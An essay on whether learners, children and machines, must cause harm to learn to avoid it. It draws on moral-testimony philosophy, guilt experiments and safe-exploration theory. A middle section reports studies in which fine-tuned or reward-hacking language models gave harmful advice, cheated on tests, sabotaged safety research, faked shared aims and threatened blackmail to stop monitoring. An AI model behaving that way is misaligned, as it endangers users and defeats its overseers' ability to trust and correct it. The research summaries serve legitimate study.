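Hills supports the demand for understanding by arguing that an act has moral worth only if the person who does it understands why it is right. On this view, a man who spares his neighbour because someone told him to deserves less credit than one who sees for himself why hurting her is wrong. Hills also thinks that moral understanding involves connecting many facts and justifications, so one sentence from somebody else cannot supply it. In Li's example, a man who has heard only that it is wrong to steal from his neighbour is unprepared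 to judge whether he may steal from a shop to feed his family.

Hopkins also raises the problem that people disagree a great deal about morality. If even the supposed experts disagree, a listener has little reason to trust any one of them. This problem is less serious for young children, because the adults around them mostly agree that hitting is bad and sharing is good.

Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony because people often judge badly when their own interests are at stake and may lack experience that others have. A person who knows this about herself does better to take advice from someone who has thought harder about the problem or has nothing to gain from the answer. Karen Jones, who also defends moral testimony, describes a man who relies on his female housemates to identify sexist behaviour because they have more experience of it. Both think that accepting a verdict can be a first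 step towards understanding it. A girl who does not see why it is unfair to keep the best toy may take her parents' word for it, and after enough such verdicts she can tell fair from unfair herself.

Sliwa can accept that a bare verdict falls short of understanding and still deny that this makes it wrong to rely on one. She and Hills could both be right, because Hills describes what a person lacks after accepting a verdict, and Sliwa describes what the person should do in the meantime.

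Most adults share the pessimists' suspicion of moral testimony. In a second study, Li asked 163 adults and 261 children aged four to six to compare two speakers who made the same claim, for example that shoving is bad. One speaker said she knew this because she had thought about it, and the other because someone had told her. American adults thought being told was the better reason only 7% of the time, and Chinese adults 24%. When the claim was about what was inside a closed container, the figures rose to 74% and 58%. Children in both countries treated moral claims and claims about the container much alike.

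The choice of examples may have exaggerated the contrast. Any adult should know without help that shoving is bad, but nobody can find out what is in a closed jar by thinking about it. One participant remarked that without the power to see into jars with her mind, the first speaker was "really just guessing". The danger of honey is like the contents of the jar, because the boy could not discover just by thinking that honey can make a baby ill.

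### Meeting a new case

Suppose the boy knows only that honey is harmful to babies, and an aunt offers his sister a dummy dipped in honey. He needs no deep understanding to see that this is still honey. But he will not know whether his sister can have honey when she turns two, because he does not know that the spores are dangerous mainly in the first year, before a child's gut can stop them from growing. His mother can fill this factual gap in a sentence, and neither Hopkins nor Hills would object to his believing her.

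A harder case arises if his grandmother wants to give the baby a taste of honey at a family feast and will be hurt if he refuses. He has to weigh a small risk of a terrible harm against a near certainty of a minor one. Hills would point out that a boy who knows only that honey is harmful can't make this comparison. Sliwa would advise him to ask his mother and remember her answer for similar cases. That is good advice if he can reach her, but otherwise he has to rely on the judgement he already has.

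Neither philosopher's position supports the knowledge claim. Hills wants people to understand why an act is wrong, and the boy would not come to understand this by giving his sister honey. If she fell ill and he managed to connect her illness to the honey, he would learn that honey is harmful to babies, which his mother could have told him. The pessimists' objection also applies mainly to moral verdicts. A boy who already thinks it wrong to make his sister ill needs only the fact about honey to reach the verdict himself.

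To avoid harm, a child must also act on what he is told, but most of these experiments measured only what children said. Rottman and colleagues cite several studies in which children behaved better after adults told them how to behave, including one by Rushton in which the effect was stronger after two months. They also cite a study by Bryan and Walbek whose results suggest otherwise.

More encouraging evidence comes from children who become vegetarians although their families eat meat. Li cites research by Hussar and Harris on such children, some of whom had learned about animal welfare from people outside the family. Presumably few of them had ever killed an animal or watched one die in a slaughterhouse. They had played a small part in the harm by eating meat, but eating it did not show them that harm. Their decision is hard to reconcile with the motivation claim, because what they heard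 was enough to make them stop. But these children are unusual, and many others who hear the same facts keep eating meat.

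## What causing harm oneself adds, and what it can teach wrongly

The motivation claim could explain why the children who hear how farm animals die go on eating meat. On this view, someone who has only heard about a harm lacks a motive that people acquire by causing one. That motive is most likely guilt, the unpleasant feeling people get when they realise they have hurt somebody.

### What a bystander does not feel

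*The prosocial functions of early social emotions* (Vaish, 2018) describes guilt as sympathy for the victim combined with awareness of having caused the harm. A girl who sees her brother hit a playmate can sympathise with the playmate, but she has nothing to feel guilty about. If guilt is what makes people hold back the next time, watching her brother doesn't give her that motive.

Young children seem to want to repair harm themselves when they think they caused it, but not when they only saw it happen. In *Children’s Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello had 128 two- and three-year-olds play with a toy train, which then had an accident that harmed one of the adults in the game. Some children thought they had caused the accident, while others saw another adult cause it. The researchers measured the children's pupils,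 which stay wide while a person is aroused. When an adult had caused the accident, the children calmed down no matter who repaired the harm. When they thought they had caused it, they calmed down if they made the repair themselves but stayed aroused if someone else did. Vaish adds that this effect was weaker in the two-year-olds.

Parents also do much of their explaining after a misdeed. Martin Hoffman studied induction, a kind of discipline in which a parent points out what the child's act did to the other person. He thought it worked because the child can see the victim and remembers what she just did. The parent's words connect the two, so her discomfort at the victim's crying becomes guilt.

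Krevans and Gibbs (1996) found that young adolescents whose parents relied on induction, which means explaining how the child's behavior affects others, were more empathic than those whose parents relied on threats and punishment, and that the more empathic ones were more helpful. Donohue (2015), in *Learning to Repair Transgressions*, cites research in which toddlers whose mothers gave such explanations made amends more often five months later. But she points out that nearly all of this research is correlational. Considerate children may invite more reasoning from their parents, or parents and children may share genes that make them considerate.

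Even if induction works as Hoffman thought, it needs only an occasion for a parent to explain the harm, and stopping a child before he hurts someone can provide one, as it sometimes could in the families Dahl filmed. A mother who catches her son's raised hand can still explain whom he would have hurt, and he still knows what he was about to do.

Having hurt someone may also give a child more to think about. Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, asked 112 children and teenagers, from preschool to tenth grade, to describe one time a peer had hurt them and one time they had hurt a peer. The two kinds of story were equally long and described similar acts. When the children had been hurt, they mostly talked about themselves and told a fairly coherent story, but when they had hurt someone else, their stories were less coherent and kept switching between their own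 experience and the other child's. Wainryb and her co-authors think that children develop moral understanding by reflecting on how they interpreted such events. If so, telling a story that has to include two points of view may be especially good practice.

The same stories also show how easily the practice can go wrong. Most of the children condemned the acts that had hurt them, but nearly half judged their own harmful act right or partly right. Some of those acts may have been justified, since children sometimes hurt a friend for a good reason. But Wainryb and her co-authors also cite research comparing hypothetical misdeeds with real ones at children's schools. Children condemned both, but they had more trouble explaining why the real ones were wrong and were less inclined to say that such acts are wrong in general.

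Donohue's own experiment suggests that what toddlers learn by watching may not help them when they think they have hurt someone. She showed some two- and three-year-olds a video of one adult comforting another by doing something unusual with an unfamiliar object, such as a cleaning mitt. The toddlers then came to believe they had caused their parent pain and sadness. They were no more likely to copy the action than toddlers who had not seen an adult comfort anyone. In an earlier study by Donohue and two colleagues, toddlers who had only witnessed their parent's distress did copy what they had seen.

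This may be the best evidence that what people learn as bystanders doesn't carry over to when they cause harm themselves. It is still weak, because Donohue tested only 54 children, divided among three groups, and a child who is upset may forget a video. The lesson was also about making amends after harm, not avoiding it. Believing that they had hurt their parent did not by itself teach the toddlers what to do about it.

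### Guilt about harm that never happened

No child in Donohue's experiment had hurt a parent, and none in Hepach's had caused the accident. In Hepach's experiment, an adult secretly drove the train by remote control, and the researchers later showed the children that a broken track was to blame. Psychologists have staged mishaps like these since the 1990s. In one common version, an experimenter lends the child a treasured teddy bear whose arm is rigged to fall off.

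In *Guilt in young children* (2002), Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues used such mishaps. They led 106 children to believe that they had damaged valuable objects, twice at each of 22, 33 and 45 months. Children who showed more guilt than others at one age tended to do so at the next. They were also less likely to break rules when the researchers tested them at 56 months.

A child who tries to mend a broken bear may feel guilty, but she may also feel sorry for its owner or just like fixing things. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello separated these motives in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, which reports on 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. According to The Atlantic's *When Guilt Is Good*, the children played with a marble track next to a tower of blocks that an experimenter said she had worked hard to build. A marble then knocked over part of the tower. In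 some versions the child seemed to be at fault, and in others an adult did. In some versions the damage did not harm anyone.

The three-year-olds did most to repair the tower when they seemed to have knocked it over and its owner was worse off as a result. Neither sympathy nor a preference for tidiness can explain this, since both would have affected the other versions too. The two-year-olds did more to repair it whenever someone was harmed, no matter who seemed responsible, so they showed sympathy but no sign of guilt.

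Older children can say how they feel. In *Functions of Guilt and Reparative Behaviors in Middle Childhood*, Donohue (2018) led children aged six to ten to believe they had upset a peer. These children gave the peer more stickers than children who believed they had pleased a peer. They also reported feeling less guilty after making amends, but a group with no chance to make amends did not.

In these experiments, to feel guilty, the children only had to believe they had done harm. A defender of the motivation claim can still argue that a learner must at least believe this, but that is a much weaker claim. It allows someone to acquire the motive through an unpleasant few minutes of their own, without ever making another person worse off. Parents can hardly raise a child by staging accidents with teddy bears, but children also blame themselves by mistake in ordinary life, as a toddler might when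 she bumps into a table just as her mother drops a cup.

A better defence is that these children had already caused harm. By 22 months nearly every child has hit or kicked someone, and the staged mishaps may have worked only because real ones had taught the children how it feels to be at fault. No experiment rules this out, but the differences Kochanska and her colleagues found do not support it. Children who were fearful in other situations showed more guilt, and children whose mothers relied more on power-assertive discipline showed less. The researchers concluded that fearfulness makes a child prone to guilt, which makes her less likely to break rules. All 106 children went through the same mishaps, so the study does not show that the mishaps themselves improved anyone's behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to put only some children through a staged mishap and compare how often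 the two groups hurt people.

People can also feel guilty about harm they had no part in. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* reports that by the age of five, children show signs of guilt when a member of their own group does something wrong. Findings differ on whether they then try to make amends. Vaish describes an experiment in which five-year-olds accepted more responsibility for damage by their own group but did no more to repair it. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* (Nikolić and Hepach, 2026) describes a later study in which Chinese children aged five and six did apologise and help to put things right.

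The misdeed doesn't have to seem real, either. *Children’s Sympathy, Guilt, and Moral Reasoning in Helping, Cooperation, and Sharing* reports a six-year study in which researchers described misdeeds to children and noted whether the children said they would feel guilty or sad. Those feelings were only correlated with the development of sharing, and sharing is different from refraining from harm. Still, the study suggests that children who can imagine feeling guilty may not need to hurt somebody to learn that they would.

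These studies support a modest version of the motivation claim. Believing oneself responsible adds something that sympathy lacks, at least from the age of three, and most children probably first acquire that belief by really hurting someone, though it does not follow that they have to. Kochanska and Aksan, in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, trace early conscience to a child's eagerness to go along with what her parents teach, which she can have before any particular misdeed. Nikolić, Brummelman and colleagues (2023), in *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood*, found that after a staged mishap, children aged two to five were quicker to help the experimenter whose toy had broken if their parents were warm and often talked about what people think and feel.

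### Recoiling from an act never performed

Guilt comes after an act, but to avoid harm a person has to hold back beforehand. The psychologist Fiery Cushman distinguishes two feelings that could make someone hold back: aversion to the outcome, such as the victim's pain, and aversion to the action itself, whatever its result. The two usually occur together, but pretend violence separates them because nobody is hurt. People who fired a fake gun in a study by Cushman and his colleagues still tensed up, and more so than people who only watched someone else fire it.

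This distinction gives the motivation claim its best theoretical support. Someone who dislikes only the outcome has to think of it every time, and may fail to when she is angry or in a hurry. Model-free learning could produce an aversion to the action itself, which doesn't depend on that thought. On this account, a child who has hit people and seen it turn out badly will avoid hitting without having to think, whereas a child who has only heard that it hurts will have to remind herself.

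The fake gun is also a problem for this account, because the aversion must have spread from something other than shooting people. It may come from milder acts, such as throwing a stone, or from being told off for pointing a toy gun. In this theory, a trial-and-error learner needs something unpleasant to follow the act, but a scolding works as well as a victim's cry, so nobody has to be hurt. A father who shouts whenever his daughter raises her hand could teach her to dislike raising it before she has hit anybody.

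People may also learn this kind of aversion unusually easily. Lockwood and colleagues compare harmful acts to snakes and spiders, which people learn to fear faster than most things. They suggest that it may be useful to turn avoiding harm to others into a habit quickly because it matters so much in social life. They also cite evidence that people tend not to consider harmful acts as options.

Their shock experiment tested whether people chose by trial and error or by planning. In each round, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to one coloured zone but led to the other about 30% of the time. In the zone, the participant made a second choice, which resulted in either a shock or no shock. Suppose a picture led to its less common zone and then to a shock. Someone who planned ahead would choose the same picture again, because it would probably lead to the other zone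 next time. A trial-and-error learner would avoid it, because it had just turned out badly. The participants used both approaches, but relied more on trial and error when choosing for the stranger than for themselves. The title of a 2026 paper, *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, describes a similar pattern that varies with how much people care about others.

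The participants could learn to avoid harm by trial and error, the kind of learning that seems most dependent on causing harm, without hurting anyone while they learned. During the choices, they were responding to a signal that someone would be shocked, or might be. Only a tenth of the shocks they had accumulated for the stranger were delivered, and only at the end of the session.

### When harm pays

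Causing harm isn't enough to produce the motive either. In the 1980s Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children a story about a child who steals another child's sweets. Most four-year-olds knew that stealing is wrong, but said the thief would feel good because he got what he wanted. Most eight-year-olds said he would feel bad. Psychologists call the younger children's answer the happy victimiser finding.

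The four-year-olds fit the first half of the motivation claim, since they knew that the theft was wrong but apparently didn't think that knowing this would do much to spoil the thief's pleasure. But they had been hitting people and grabbing toys for about three years. If causing harm teaches children that it feels bad, they should have expected the thief to feel bad too. However, a child who says that the thief is happy may be thinking only of the sweets. Three-year-olds who seem to have knocked over someone's tower try to rebuild it, so children evidently feel something like guilt before they expect other people to feel it.

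The psychologist Gerald Patterson explained how harm can become a habit. A mother tells her son to turn off the television, and he screams and kicks her. She gives in, and he calms down. He has learned that kicking works, and she has learned that giving in calms him, so both are likely to do the same next time. Patterson called this process coercion. He and his colleagues also observed it among children at nursery school. Victims usually gave way, and a child whose attack had succeeded tended to attack the same victim again in the same way. Some children who were passive at first began to attack others after successfully hitting back.

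The attackers in Patterson's study saw their victims' distress, which should have put them off according to Blair's theory, but they also got the toy. The rats that kept pressing the lever for three sugar pellets while their neighbour got a shock were in a similar position. When harm brings both a cry and a reward, the lesson depends on which matters more to the learner, so a child who cares little about crying may learn mainly that hitting works. Experience can therefore widen the gap between children who already care about others and children who don't.

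Some children who do feel bad about causing harm learn to avoid the person they harmed. Guilt is feeling bad about a particular act, whereas shame is feeling that one is a bad person. Nikolić and Hepach describe two studies in which some young children avoided the experimenter after a toy seemed to break in their hands, and rarely confessed or tried to mend it. These children later helped her less. The studies had no control group of children whose toy broke through no fault of their own, so general upset rather than shame could explain the result. Still, a child who avoids someone after hurting them gets little practice in treating people better.

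Luck can also make experience misleading. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) describes two nannies who each leave an infant in a locked car on a hot day. One infant survives because the car's vents happen to be open, and the other dies. Both nannies did the same dangerous thing, but if the first learns only from what happened, she will wrongly conclude that it was safe.

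Young children are especially likely to learn in this way. Cushman and his co-authors told children aged four to eight about Jack, who throws a ball towards its box but breaks his mother's mirror, and Cliff, who aims at the mirror but gets the ball into the box. The younger children judged the boys more by what happened, and less by what they meant to do, than the older children did. A four-year-old who judges herself the same way will feel worse about an accident than about trying to hit someone and missing, even though trying to hit people is the behaviour she most needs to give up.

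### Misconduct in training language models

Developers can make a language model practise misconduct much more systematically than any child does. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence for getting money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

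By the definition used here, the model caused no harm during this training, since it was only learning to reproduce flawed code. But that code would harm people if used, and after practising it, the model became more inclined to harm people in other ways. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models did not change in the same way when they trained on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code presented as teaching material. The apparent purpose of the code therefore mattered as well as its flaws.

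Rewarding a model for cheating can also lead to other harmful behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share their trainers' aims. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the general result in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In the training runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating nearly every time. It also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. It showed no such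 change in the runs where it never learned to cheat.

Domingues and colleagues have since measured how much this varies. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the training subject. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. A model that misbehaved in half its answers before fine-tuning and three quarters afterwards would score 0.5.

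| Model | Average increase, all eight kinds | Increase in deception | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
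| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Deception increased in every model, though only negligibly in the last one. Even before the training, roughly half to two thirds of the models' answers to these questions were deceptive, so a large score here can reflect a fairly small rise. When the researchers trained the models on the same questions with good answers, misbehaviour hardly increased, which shows the bad answers were responsible. Ministral-3-14B's top score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also became worse at ordinary tasks. The last model's near-zero score may be due to its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged.

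The insecure code that started this research now looks like one of the weaker examples. Averaged over the eight models, training on it produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions Betley and colleagues had used. It did increase discrimination by 0.18, an effect those questions had not detected.

Other researchers doubt that the models acquire anything like a bad character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misbehaviour spreads mainly to requests that the original model represents internally in much the same way as the training examples. Answers were less harmful the further a request was from those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.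 *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to end the misbehaviour almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly make the models worse and then better again.

These results show that the spread is narrower and more fragile than it first appeared, but they don't support the idea that practising harm teaches a learner to avoid it. The comparison with children is still imperfect, because a toddler who hits someone usually hears a cry or a sharp "no", while these models were trained on misconduct as the correct answer or rewarded for it. They are more like Patterson's boy, whose mother gave in, than a child whose mother explains what a kick feels like. To test the motivation claim on a machine, researchers would have to let one model produce harmful answers and penalise each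 answer, teach another only from descriptions of the same harms, and compare how the two behave when they have an incentive to cause harm.

Jose and Stastny tested whether an explanation changes what a model learns from cheating. In some runs, the instructions for each task included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. Another group tried such instructions on other models and found no measurable benefit. In other runs, Jose and Stastny gave the explanation in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when someone argued against it. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour,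 while models that had neither the documents nor the instructions scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Hoffman thought that a child learns most from an explanation when she has just acted. Timing mattered in this experiment too, since the explanation limited misbehaviour elsewhere when it came with the act but not when it came beforehand, although here it excused the act instead of condemning it.

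## Safe exploration: what trial and error cannot learn without harm

The language models that learned to cheat had already processed many descriptions of blackmail and fraud, so we cannot tell from their training what practice alone teaches. The knowledge claim is strongest for a learner that starts with no text, no instincts and nobody to ask. A short proof shows that such a learner cannot find out that an act is catastrophic without doing it. The proof also shows what kinds of help would change this.

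### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a machine makes coffee in an office. An unlabelled jar of white powder that the machine has never used stands beside the coffee. In one possible world, the powder is a tonic that makes each cup twice as good for the person who drinks it. In the other, it is a poison that kills the first person who drinks it. The two worlds are otherwise identical.

As long as the machine serves plain coffee, it observes the same things whether the powder is poison or a tonic. The probability p that it ever uses the powder must therefore be the same in both cases. If the powder is poison, the machine kills someone with probability p, and if it is a tonic, the machine has probability 1 − p of never finding out.

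Suppose a plain cup is worth 1 point of welfare and a cup with the tonic is worth 2. The machine will serve 1,000 cups, and it decides before the first one whether to use the powder in all of them.

| Probability of using the powder | If it is poison: chance of killing someone | If it is a tonic: average welfare missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 points |
| 1% | 1% | 990 points |
| 50% | 50% | 500 points |
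| 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The machine can reduce the risk in one world only by giving up more in the other. Waiting does not help, because the machine learns no more about the powder from the thousandth plain cup than from the first. Rare experiments do not help much either. A machine that adds powder to each cup with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of using it at least once in 1,000 cups.

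Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a harsher version. In one world, one action earns a point every round, and the other leads to a trap, a state the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. The agent has to take one of the two actions, so it cannot stay safe by doing nothing, and every possible learning algorithm does badly in at least one of the worlds.

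The knowledge claim is true for a learner with no prior and no help, but this does not mean the learner has to cause harm. A machine that never opens the jar never poisons anyone. It has not learned to avoid harm, though, because it would leave the jar shut even if it held a tonic. Inaction can also cause harm. If the jar held a medicine that someone in the office needed to survive, leaving it shut would be fatal.

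A prior would give the machine a basis for choosing. Suppose it counts a death as a loss of a million points. Since the most it can gain is 1,000 points, it should use the powder only if the chance of poison is below about one in a thousand. But it cannot learn that chance by making plain coffee, however many cups it makes.

### Agents that have to try everything

Aiming lower does not necessarily keep a learner safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered agents that only have to do as well as possible eventually, starting from wherever they have ended up. By this standard, an agent that falls into a trap is still optimal if it makes the best of the trap. They proved that if an agent is sure to meet this standard in every environment that a computer could simulate, and ways for it to be destroyed keep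 arising in the real environment, it will end up either destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof resembles the argument about the jar. Suppose the agent has tried some action nine times without much benefit. In one possible world consistent with those nine tries, a tenth brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that must do well in every world cannot ignore this one, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies to the eleventh try and every later one. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. It can avoid destruction only by becoming "incapacitated", which here means losing the ability to reach destruction.

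The theorem does not apply to an agent that is already certain of near-perfect rewards forever, since that agent could stop exploring. For other agents, it covers any event, not just their own destruction. Such an agent will eventually poison someone if it keeps having opportunities to do so.

People avoid this fate by not insisting on doing well in every possible world. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible world and updates it as evidence comes in, can also stop exploring. In an example from the paper, a familiar action earns half a point per step, and there is an even chance that another action will eventually start to earn a full point. Trying the other action once at the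 start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn a point falls to 1 in 103, which is too low to justify giving up half a point for another try.

The Bayesian agent may miss the best action, and its safety depends on its prior. If the prior assigns a low probability to a jar containing poison, the agent will open the jar.

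### What makes the worlds distinguishable

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and groups solutions by their assumptions. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, as if the person who drank the poison could be revived. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as a label on the jar. A few let the agent ask for help, such as by asking somebody what the powder is.

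It also helps if harm increases gradually. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that cannot ask for help but has a routine that works in familiar situations. In each round it either follows the routine or abstains, which is always safe but teaches it nothing about what the routine would have done. They assume that the routine's results change gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent can then try the routine in slightly unfamiliar situations, where the harm from a mistake is limited, and learn from the results. They proved that if new situations keep coming from a fixed source, the agent's average loss per round compared with the best possible choices shrinks towards zero. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the two-world argument applies again and no algorithm can guarantee this.

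An agent like this may still cause harm to learn, but it keeps the harm small. If the harm were proportional to the dose, the coffee machine could start with a grain of powder and stop when someone felt slightly ill. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* leaves this kind of learning to future work, and gives the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after a serious but not fatal case of food poisoning.

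A learner can sometimes avoid causing even mild harm, because two worlds rarely differ in only one respect. A poison and a tonic have different molecules, and may smell different or dissolve at different rates. *Trial without Error* points out that chemists know to avoid certain chemicals nobody has ever been exposed to, because they have learned from safe experiments how substances react and can infer the danger. A model-based learner could in principle do the same. The proof rules this out by assuming that the worlds differ only in the powder's effect, so it shows what can go wrong in the worst case, but not how often real learners face that case.

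### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, so they give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent sees its situation and can ask what the mentor would do. It never observes how risky its own actions were, so everything it learns about danger comes from the mentor's answers rather than from harm it has caused.

The agent decides when to ask as follows.

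1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and records the answer.

It also asks at random from time to time, so that the algorithm in the first step keeps improving.

The third step relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's answer from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. For example, if L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, reusing the answer raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.001.

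The assumption can fail if the agent measures similarity badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots only by size would treat a dangerous one like a safe one. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way for machines to do this.

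Even a mentor and local generalisation do not guarantee safety in general. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, then in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. This happens because many tiny risks add up. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions in 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own right answer, and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least nine tenths of the kinds, so by guessing between two actions it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

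The agent does much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless. In that case, the longer the agent is due to run, the closer its total risk of catastrophe comes to the mentor's, and the smaller the share of steps on which it asks for help. Total risk matters because even a one-in-a-thousand risk per step makes catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 steps. The 2025 paper adds that the agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without anyone resetting its environment after a mistake.

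The number of questions depends heavily on how complicated the situations are. By the formula in the 2025 paper, leaving out constants, an agent that runs for a million steps asks about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000, more than one every two steps, if it takes ten numbers. Describing a situation with a camera image takes thousands of numbers. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason, and suggests that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

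Kosoy's agent needs to turn to its advisor far fewer times, but it starts with more knowledge. It has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how its advisor behaves, one of which is true. It acts on its own only if the advisor would sometimes take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and learns from what happens. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Under these assumptions, the number of handovers grows only with about the fourth root of how far ahead the agent plans, so an agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead makes about ten times as many handovers.

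Kosoy's agent can also outperform its advisor, because it learns which of the advisor's safe actions works best. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* only approaches its mentor's performance, and it may poison people if its mentor sometimes does.

With a mentor, even an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment can learn to avoid harm without first causing it. The mentor still has to know what is dangerous, and may have learned it from other people's injuries, as doctors learned from sick babies that infants should not eat honey. But one mentor's knowledge can serve any number of agents.

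### Starting from something safe

When no mentor is available, designers can give the agent some of that knowledge beforehand. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent must collect as much reward as possible while keeping a separate measure, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. With some methods, designers specify exactly which actions would break the limit, so the agent has nothing to learn about harm. With others, they give the agent one safe policy and let it look for a better one.

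Wendl, As and colleagues took the second approach in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), with a method called SOOPER. The agent starts with a cautious policy that engineers obtained from a simulator or old recordings. It builds a model of its surroundings and practises in that model, where crashes hurt nobody. Before each real-world action, it adds up the harm so far, the harm expected from taking the action and then returning to the cautious policy, and a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. If the total reaches the limit, it follows the cautious policy instead.

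Suppose the limit on harm is 10 and the agent has already caused 6. If it estimates that going ahead will add 3, including the penalty for uncertainty, it can do so. If it estimates 5, it has to fall back. As the agent gathers experience, its model becomes more certain, so the penalty shrinks and it can try more. The penalty makes the agent more cautious about actions it knows little about, unlike the simple agents described earlier, which treat anything untried as promising.

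Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER very probably stays within the limit in every round of training, not just at the end. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In each of five runs, the car started with a policy from a simulator and then trained on the real track. It ended up earning about twice the reward of the original policy and stayed within its limit throughout.

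This is good evidence that a machine can improve in the real world without first making the mistakes it needs to avoid, but the guarantee is narrow. It limits the average harm in each round, so it can allow some collisions if the limit is above zero. It requires a cautious policy that is in fact safe, and known bounds on how quickly things can change. The agent also learns in separate rounds and starts each one afresh, which is possible with a model car but not after a collision has injured a pedestrian.

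Safety limits can also produce a robot that does nothing useful. *UniIntervene* (2026) points out that methods of this kind can keep a robot out of danger but cannot detect when a safe robot is making no progress.

### Blocking the harmful act

A person can also let the learner choose its own actions and block the dangerous ones. *Trial without Error*, a 2017 paper by William Saunders and three colleagues, tested this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced any action that would cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker replaced the person, and the agent continued learning at full speed.

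Nothing in these games hurts anyone, so the researchers chose which events to treat as catastrophes. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | With the human and then the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
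| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames |

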